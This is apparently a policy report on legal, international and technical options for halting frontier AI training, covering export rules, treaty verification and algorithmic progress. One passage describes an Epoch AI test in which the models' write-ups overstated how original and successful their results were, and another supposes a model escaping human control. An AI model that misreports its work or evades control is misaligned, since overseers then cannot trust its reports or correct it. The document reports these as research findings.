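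The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process, which normally means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger, with a hearing afterward. But that law required a decision on mine owners' requests for temporary relief within five days. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a lab could wait 40 days for a ruling from the same official who had ordered it to stop. Congress would make the power easier to defend in court by shortening that wait.

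The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse. It points out that a president with secret control over AI releases could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants public disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

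Labs could also claim that a halt violates freedom of speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to express ideas. The argument is weaker for model weights, since nobody writes or reads them to communicate ideas. Courts are also more lenient toward rules that apply regardless of content, as a halt based only on the size of a training run would. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, partly because the government's reasons did not depend on the content of the videos. An order that targeted a model because of the opinions in its output would be much harder to defend.

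The government could owe labs very large sums in compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for property it takes, which would probably include chips seized from a lab but probably not cover a temporary ban on using them for training. The owners of the gold mines the government closed in 1942 sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958, even though the mines had been shut for almost three years. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A permanent ban on all large training runs would give the labs a stronger claim, but their chips would still be valuable for inference.

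It is also unclear how far the government can make companies help enforce a halt. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses the privacy problems of making chips report how customers use them, and cites Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before a court could decide, so the case left the law unsettled. Cloud companies' billing records would raise fewer problems because the companies already collect them.

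### Which powers reach training

| Power | Who would use it | What it reaches | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could reach training** | | | |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use and release of a named model | Immediate |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce; CAISI | Dangerous models; later, inputs such as compute | Almost immediate for emergency orders; 18 months for most of the rest |
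| Injunction | Judge, at a plaintiff's request | Whatever the legal claim supports | Hours to weeks |
| Defense Production Act, if renewed | President | Possibly training, by reassigning chips | Probably days; untested |
| IEEPA | President | Foreign developers' training on American chips; American labs doubtful | Same day |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Foreign access to models, and foreign staff's work on them | Same day |
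| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security | Running models; training unclear | Fast, once rules exist |
| **Would not stop a current run** | | | |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Models on the EU market | Probably months |
| State frontier laws | State attorneys general | Reports and penalties | After a violation |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Federal regulator | Release | Before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Release and use | After an evaluator's report |
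| White House accord | No one | Voluntary commitments | No legal force |
| Data-center moratorium | Local, state or national government | Future sites | Years |

A president could probably combine several of the existing powers with informal pressure to stop training at the leading American labs for a few weeks, before the courts had ruled on many of those actions. A single successful lawsuit could end a longer halt on the same basis. Congress would need to let an official act on evidence that frontier training in general is dangerous before that official could stop all large runs at once. The emergency power in the July FRONTIER Act requires a separate finding about each model.

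## Would training move to other countries?

A restriction on AI training in one country could fail if a lab relocated, if it rented chips in another country, or if a foreign rival kept training. When governments restricted dangerous biology research, the work continued in other countries' existing programs more often than it moved abroad. AI labs have more money than biology labs and a stronger motive to move, but they also need far more hardware.

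### What a lab would have to move

No frontier lab is known to have moved abroad to escape a restriction on training, so the times below are rough estimates. They are for the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs about 29,000 H100 chips and 40 megawatts for 100 days. They also assume that no government tries to block the move.

| What the lab needs abroad | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
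| Weights and code | Hours | Copying several terabytes |
| Capital | Days to months | Finding new investors, if the old ones stay behind |
| Key staff | One to six months | Visas, families and persuasion |
| Rented chips | Weeks to months | Finding enough free chips at one site |
| Chips shipped from home | Three to nine months | Export licenses, installation and testing |
| A building with power | Four months to three years | Connection to the grid |

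The weights are the easiest part of a training project to move abroad. A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger than the weights alone, but it would take only a few hours to copy over a fast commercial connection.

Getting power is usually the slowest part of moving training to another country. A lab can do most of the other work at the same time, so the power supply usually determines when training can start. xAI says it built the first stage of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it started with an empty factory. A site on bare land normally takes more than a year. A lab with no site abroad would probably lose between six months and two years, so moving would be pointless if the restriction were a halt of a few weeks, but the lab would have a much better reason to move under a permanent cap.

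Whether staff would move is the hardest part to predict. Barnett warns that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate with monitoring. But American sanctions law applies to US citizens wherever they live, and Congress could write a training restriction the same way. A lab that moved would also have to leave behind its American parent company, and perhaps its American investors and customers, so in practice relocating would mean starting a new foreign company with some of the old one's staff.

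### Renting chips abroad

Renting a cluster abroad is much faster than relocating a lab, because researchers in San Francisco can run a cluster in Malaysia over the internet. But the US government could still forbid an American company to do training runs above a certain size anywhere in the world. It could give the same order to the American cloud companies that own most of the world's AI chips, including the chips at their foreign sites.

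A foreign lab could escape both orders only by renting from a foreign owner. The US government would then have no authority over either company, and its main remaining influence would be over the chips.

### How far American rules follow the chips

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes using chips to extend a pause abroad. The US government would ask every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there to stop new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Taken literally, the last condition would miss most AI chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. US export rules cover far more chips, because they can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Europe if its production depends on American technology.

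Until recently, those rules had a large gap because they stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them in another country. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

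According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on that many chips, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 38 days.

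The rule adds together data centers that operate as a single network, so an owner can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between linked buildings. It also covers changes of use, so a company in Thailand that buys chips for local customers may need a license if it later rents them to a Chinese lab. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions."

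After a disaster, the Commerce Department could perhaps write a similar rule based on the size of a training run instead of the customer's nationality. It could do this quickly, since the November rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comments to follow. Enforcing the new rule would be harder because the United States can't switch off a chip in someone else's building. Its main threat is to withhold future chips, which matters a lot to a data center owner who wants to keep up with competitors but much less to a government that already has enough chips for the run it wants.

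The current rules would also do little to stop American labs from training abroad. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying users with American headquarters as long as the exporter reports the shipment. A government that restricted training at home would need to end that exemption.

### What happened to Moonshot

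Most of the early evidence about the November rule concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Nvidia chips and using others in Thailand, probably for training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

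Moonshot wanted more chips for its next model, Kimi K4, which Chen described as significantly larger than K3 (*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, 2026). In early November, Hess reported that the company was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). American law did not then restrict such rentals.

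Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia the same week the US government announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At $2 per H100-hour, $150 million would buy about 3.1 million chip-days, slightly more than the example 10²⁶ FLOP run would need. The rule therefore seems to have stopped, or at least delayed, Moonshot's access to enough computing for a very large training run before anyone had to enforce it.

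Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one company's forecast, made within days of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot may find other chips. Even if the forecast is right, the company would still train new models, though about half as often or less.

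### Diverted chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could do almost five of the example runs at once, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

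The known cases are big enough to make such estimates plausible. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million that may have contained Nvidia chips. That December, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. According to a 2025 New York Times report, American officials have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed said it followed the law.

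Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by citing reports that chips had been diverted to Chinese-owned companies and that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

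Even with leaks on this scale, export controls can leave a rival with far fewer chips than it would otherwise buy, but the leaked chips could be enough for a training run above a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Capacity in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

The largest project in the Gulf is a campus in Abu Dhabi that American and Emirati partners announced in May 2025. They plan 5 gigawatts in total and expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. That first stage would have enough power for about five of the example runs at once. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s, so either company's full allotment could support about three example runs.

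In Southeast Asia, Singapore has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centers. The Malaysian state of Johor, across the border, had several hundred megawatts operating in 2025 and several gigawatts planned. Much of this capacity runs ordinary business software and websites on hardware poorly suited to training, so the totals overstate how much AI training could move there.

Both regions clearly have the capacity for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but would struggle to take in all of a leading lab's work. They also rely on American chips, which the Gulf states need licenses to import, so a Gulf government that welcomed a fleeing lab would risk its own supply. Bernabei and colleagues point out that countries building up their AI industries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, might resist joining an American-led system that held those industries back. They might resist more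 strongly if the United States exempted itself.

### A rival that keeps training

China has its own labs, chips and power, so nothing would have to move there. Yu (2026) wrote in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed close to leading American systems even though the company had comparatively little computing power.

Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Huawei's Horinger site alone has the equivalent of 81,000. That site's chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months at 40% of their rated speed, or longer if they are as inefficient as Epoch AI suspects. So China could probably match the scale of 2025 American frontier training using only domestic sites, but not the scale that the largest American sites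 now allow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without stopping anyone else, the paper estimates that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

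Overtaking a leader that has stopped is harder than catching up with it, though. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. If Chinese labs learn a lot from American models, they would have less to copy during an American halt and might slow down too. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, so a government deciding whether to pause could not count on it.

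### A proposed international cap

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task until someone can build it safely. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that other countries could join. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had a similar aim, but the newer proposal gives much more detail about how inspectors would enforce it.

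The agreement would divide training runs by size:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show them its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no approval needed.

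A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. The main cap is very low by current standards. Beam's pre-training used more than three times as much compute, and California's threshold is a hundred times higher. The researchers chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they wanted to leave a margin for algorithmic progress, which they would also try to restrict.

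Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and move it to a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do a medium-sized run but not easily a forbidden one.

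Inspectors would also track new chips. Barnett's sketch of a cap, which is based on this proposal, includes the same tracking. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, and members could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, by disrupting the violating project themselves.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist. Their timetable also looks very optimistic. As Bernabei and colleagues recount, seven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the speech that started serious talks. Countries then took three more years to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which took effect a year later. A disaster might speed up the process, but governments would have to settle much of the technical detail beforehand.

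### How inspectors could check a cap

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two problems. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared data centers are doing what it says, and that it has no undeclared ones. The researchers describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
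| Chip security features | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Countries may not trust the maker; old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record data passing between chips | Nobody has developed them fully |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with declared work and rerun samples of it | Technical problems remain unsolved |
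| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Each country watches the other | Hard to prove findings to third parties |

The three methods that rely on people could start soon. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around the other three until engineers have done much more work on them. Ansari similarly concludes that the hardware a treaty would need most is the least developed. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing to build the limit into the chips, which could stop after a set number of operations. Such chips would make cheating harder, but they would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

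The two proposals are also hard to combine because they target projects of different sizes. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, while the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to find clusters of 17 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

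Ten thousand H100s, by contrast, would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or half that in 8-bit arithmetic. Governments using satellites and spies could therefore come much closer to verifying a cap near 10²⁶ today, but that cap would permit models that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

A complete halt is easier to verify than a cap. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could turn off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips had no power. Nobody would need to examine secret code to tell training from inference. But the chips also serve customers, so the cost would rise every day. This could work for a few weeks after a disaster, while governments were frightened enough to accept the cost.

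### Would rivals allow inspections of military sites?

A cap would have little effect if each country could train whatever it liked in military data centers. Barnett offers the START nuclear arms treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1991, and inspectors visited the other side's sites hundreds of times in the first few years.

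The precedent is encouraging but only partly applies to AI. START inspectors mostly counted missiles, bombers and warheads, which they could do without learning how to build them. AI inspectors would have to learn something about the computations on a chip, and a military might regard those as its most important secrets. A few hidden warheads would also have made little difference when each side could deploy 6,000, but one hidden cluster could matter much more if it produced a decisive AI system.

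START also took nine years of on-and-off negotiation between countries with roughly equal arsenals. American companies, by contrast, own more than ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, so a common cap would require the United States to give up its lead. Inspections under New START, the last treaty in the series, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

Scher and colleagues try to make inspection more acceptable by letting sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors. Countries could also compare satellite images, power use and chip sales records. These methods might expose a very large secret site, but they can't show what a known military data center is computing. The most likely outcome is therefore an agreement that covers commercial sites and leaves military ones partly or wholly outside. It would slow frontier AI development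 by companies, but the danger of a secret government program would remain.

### China's response to an American disaster, and the reverse

If an American model caused a disaster, China's leaders could treat it as a warning about the technology or as proof of American carelessness. They would be tempted to blame carelessness, since an American pause would give Chinese labs a chance to catch up. But China would also benefit from a mutual cap, which would take away the American lead. Its choice would probably depend on whether its leaders thought a similar disaster could happen in China. They would be much more likely to think so if a model had escaped human control and spread through Chinese networks than if the accident had been confined to the United States.

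After a disaster in China, American officials would have a similar excuse to continue. They could blame poor Chinese safety practices, tighten controls on chip exports and argue that responsible American labs needed to stay ahead. Similarly, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, most Western governments blamed the Soviet reactor's design and kept their own reactors running. They did cooperate in other ways. Within five months, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to warn one another about nuclear accidents.

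Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that an extreme threat can bring rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. Less than a year after the crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. A first agreement on AI might similarly cover only very large training sites that each side could already see. An open conflict between the United States and China would make even that unlikely. Barnett expects that war could end talks and increase the pressure on both countries to build stronger systems.

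American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Yu reported that the allegations against Moonshot, a Chinese company, were raising tensions and putting cooperation on AI at risk. The dispute was over which chips Moonshot had used and what it had trained on them, which inspectors under an international cap would also need to establish.

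## How much would AI still improve if large training runs stopped?

Even if every country obeyed a ban on large training runs, AI would keep improving. Labs could find training methods that need less compute and get more out of the models they already have. Runs small enough to be legal would produce better models each year, so a compute threshold would protect less and less. How quickly this would happen depends mostly on the speed of algorithmic progress, and the highest estimates are about twenty times the lowest.

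### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match the performance an older method reached with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is three times as efficient. Measuring this for the whole field is hard because labs almost never train the same model twice with methods from different years. Researchers instead collect results from many models and try to separate the effects of better methods and bigger runs. Methods improved as runs grew, so researchers can't separate the two effects cleanly.

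The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that the pre-training compute language models needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold for open models.

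In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced a different method for comparing models that hadn't been tested on the same benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 often have few useful scores in common. The researchers gave each model a single number for capability and each benchmark a single number for difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They chose the numbers that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

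On the resulting scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between those two.

The next step was to relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share their methods and data but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

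e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama families imply a factor of 4 or 5, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers don't know why. The central estimate rose to 9 when they followed the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16× to 60× per year. It covers only 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits its trend line to the models that reached each level with the least compute. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that another model has reached. That is easier than going beyond it, partly because a developer can train on the stronger model's outputs. Newer models may also score well on benchmarks because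 their developers trained for those tests, and many use more inference to get their scores.

The figures differ partly because they cover different years, stages of training and models. The statistics are also weak. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a government that restricted research on algorithms could miss the main source of progress.

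### Why some gains appear only in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. Ho's 2024 paper implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but because the improvements overlapped, a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older baseline design.

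This seems to be because a few inventions help large models far more than small ones. The main one is the transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use. It replaced the LSTM, which processes text one token after another. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. By extending the trend to the compute levels of 2023, the researchers could account for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. They attribute 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

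If this is right, some of the progress credited to steady invention came from the growth of training runs, which increased the gains from existing inventions. Stopping that growth would then slow algorithmic progress as well. Progress at small scale has also been much slower than the usual figures suggest, which is reassuring for a regulator worried about small hidden clusters.

The weakness is that these results have to be extrapolated a long way. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, about 17,000 times fewer than Reflection AI's Beam. The experiments also left out post-training, which may explain much of the progress since 2023.

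### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose that some dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor of r each year. It will need 10²⁴, a hundred times less, after

ln 100 ÷ ln r years.

The table shows the result for four rates. The chip counts are for a 100-day run on H100s at 40% of their rated speed. Such a run takes about 29,000 chips today.

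| Yearly fall in compute | FLOP needed after 1 year | FLOP needed after 2 years | Chips needed after 2 years | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 290 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 8 | 1.1 |

The rate in the last row is unlikely to last long, because it would mean that eight chips could do in 2028 what takes 29,000 in 2026. But even the slowest rate, a threefold fall each year, would cause trouble for inspectors. The example run would need fewer than 1,000 chips after a little over three years, and Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site that small.

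Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.3-fold each year. Together with a threefold gain each year from better methods, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year. The example run costs about $140 million today at $2 per chip-hour. Two years later, the same result would cost about $9 million.

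To keep the same capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the threshold as quickly as methods improved. If they left it at 10²⁶ FLOP and methods kept improving threefold a year, the largest legal run two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. This calculation is less certain than the table because it concerns progress beyond the existing frontier. During a halt, nobody would be training a stronger model for others to learn from, so catch-up rates such as 60 would be poor guides to that progress.

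### How much compute research needs

Researchers need compute to find and test better methods. If they need a lot, a restriction could slow algorithmic progress, which would keep its threshold effective for longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements to pre-training used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it uses the original paper to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in a little over a day. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation because they were more efficient ways to do the same arithmetic, though testing them could still require many chips for a short time.

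Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been impossible under a strict cap. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't do much to slow it in rival countries.

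He may underestimate the effect of a cap. The papers report successful experiments but usually leave out the failures, and often leave out later large-scale tests, which can cost far more than the original work. Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Other researchers later found that it gave too little weight to data, partly because the original experiments had used small models. A field that could run only small experiments might take longer to notice such mistakes.

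Barnett finds that the compute used to develop new methods has also been growing, by a factor of about 2.5 a year among improvements that needed a significant amount. If that continues, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether. A strict cap could therefore hurt research more in the future than it would have in the past.

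On the other hand, researchers would adapt if compute were scarce. They would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and look for ideas that work with little compute. Those ideas would be the most useful to anyone training below the cap.

Barnett's caps also limit everything a research group computes, which is much stricter than a ban on individual training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than runs that large. A ban on those runs would barely affect this other work, and it would free some chips for experiments.

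Governments might therefore have to restrict research as well as training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. He thinks relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. Such a system would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would stop working well if AI could do the research.

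### If AI does the research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method on their own. The test used a recent human invention that the models had not seen, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. They had to think of a new technique, program it, run the experiments and beat a strong existing method.

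Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 didn't improve on the existing method at all. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Their write-ups made the results sound more original and more successful than they were, so a human would have had to check everything.

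The training data for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human technique. These models did not match it either, so carrying out a known idea was still difficult for them. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they say recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. The result covers only one task, and a lab can use AI for parts of a project without handing over the whole project.

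A November pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much a newer model can speed up AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, which is a form of algorithmic progress. They had help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model almost doubled the speed of the work.

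A halt on training would achieve less if existing models could fully automate AI research, because labs could keep running them and assign thousands of copies to the work. Barnett warns that such models could drive fast algorithmic progress through inference alone. Restrictions on human researchers would then matter much less, and governments would have to monitor inference too.

The speed of such progress depends partly on how large the experiments need to be. Extra AI researchers would all compete for the same chips, so if most good ideas need large tests, the gain from adding more researchers would soon shrink. But Barnett's 2025 study found that many useful ideas took only small experiments. To be safe, a government would have to assume that automated research could succeed with modest hardware.

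### Improving a model that already exists

A lab can also get better results from a finished model by using more inference, for example by letting it try a problem many times. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 give it a 99% chance.

This can take little compute. A thousand attempts by Beam at 10,000 tokens each would take about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 20 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its rated speed, if memory didn't slow it down. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a program or a mathematical proof, and badly where nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one. It can't help with a problem that the model never solves.

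Developers can also build software around a model that gives it tools, a long-term memory and the ability to work in repeated steps, and none of this work counts toward a training threshold. Ansari describes how such software can turn a model with modest abilities into a powerful agent, with much of the agent's capability coming from the software.

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, suggest how large these gains can be. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The timing fits only roughly, because the speedup began some months before the first reasoning model, and their test for such changes often gives false alarms. Still, a halt on large pre-training runs in 2024 would not have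 stopped labs from developing reasoning models.

Making a reasoning model takes further training, but often not much. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used far less compute than pre-training, although labs are now spending more on it. If the chips in Epoch AI's test were H100s, the 3,000 hours came to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than 1/20,000 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in most American laws, and well below even the 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for further training.

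Developers may also learn to spread a large run over many small sites, which would make the run harder for a regulator to notice.

### Would a halt slow progress or store it up?

Bigger training runs have provided a large share of recent progress. In the equation from Ho and colleagues, fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add about 0.30. If training runs stopped growing, the best models would improve a little more than half as fast as before, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

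Ho and colleagues also relate their scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length doubles about every four months at 0.55 units a year, and would double about every seven and a half months at 0.30. So a freeze on the size of training runs would slow AI progress considerably, but models would still improve quickly by the standards of most technologies.

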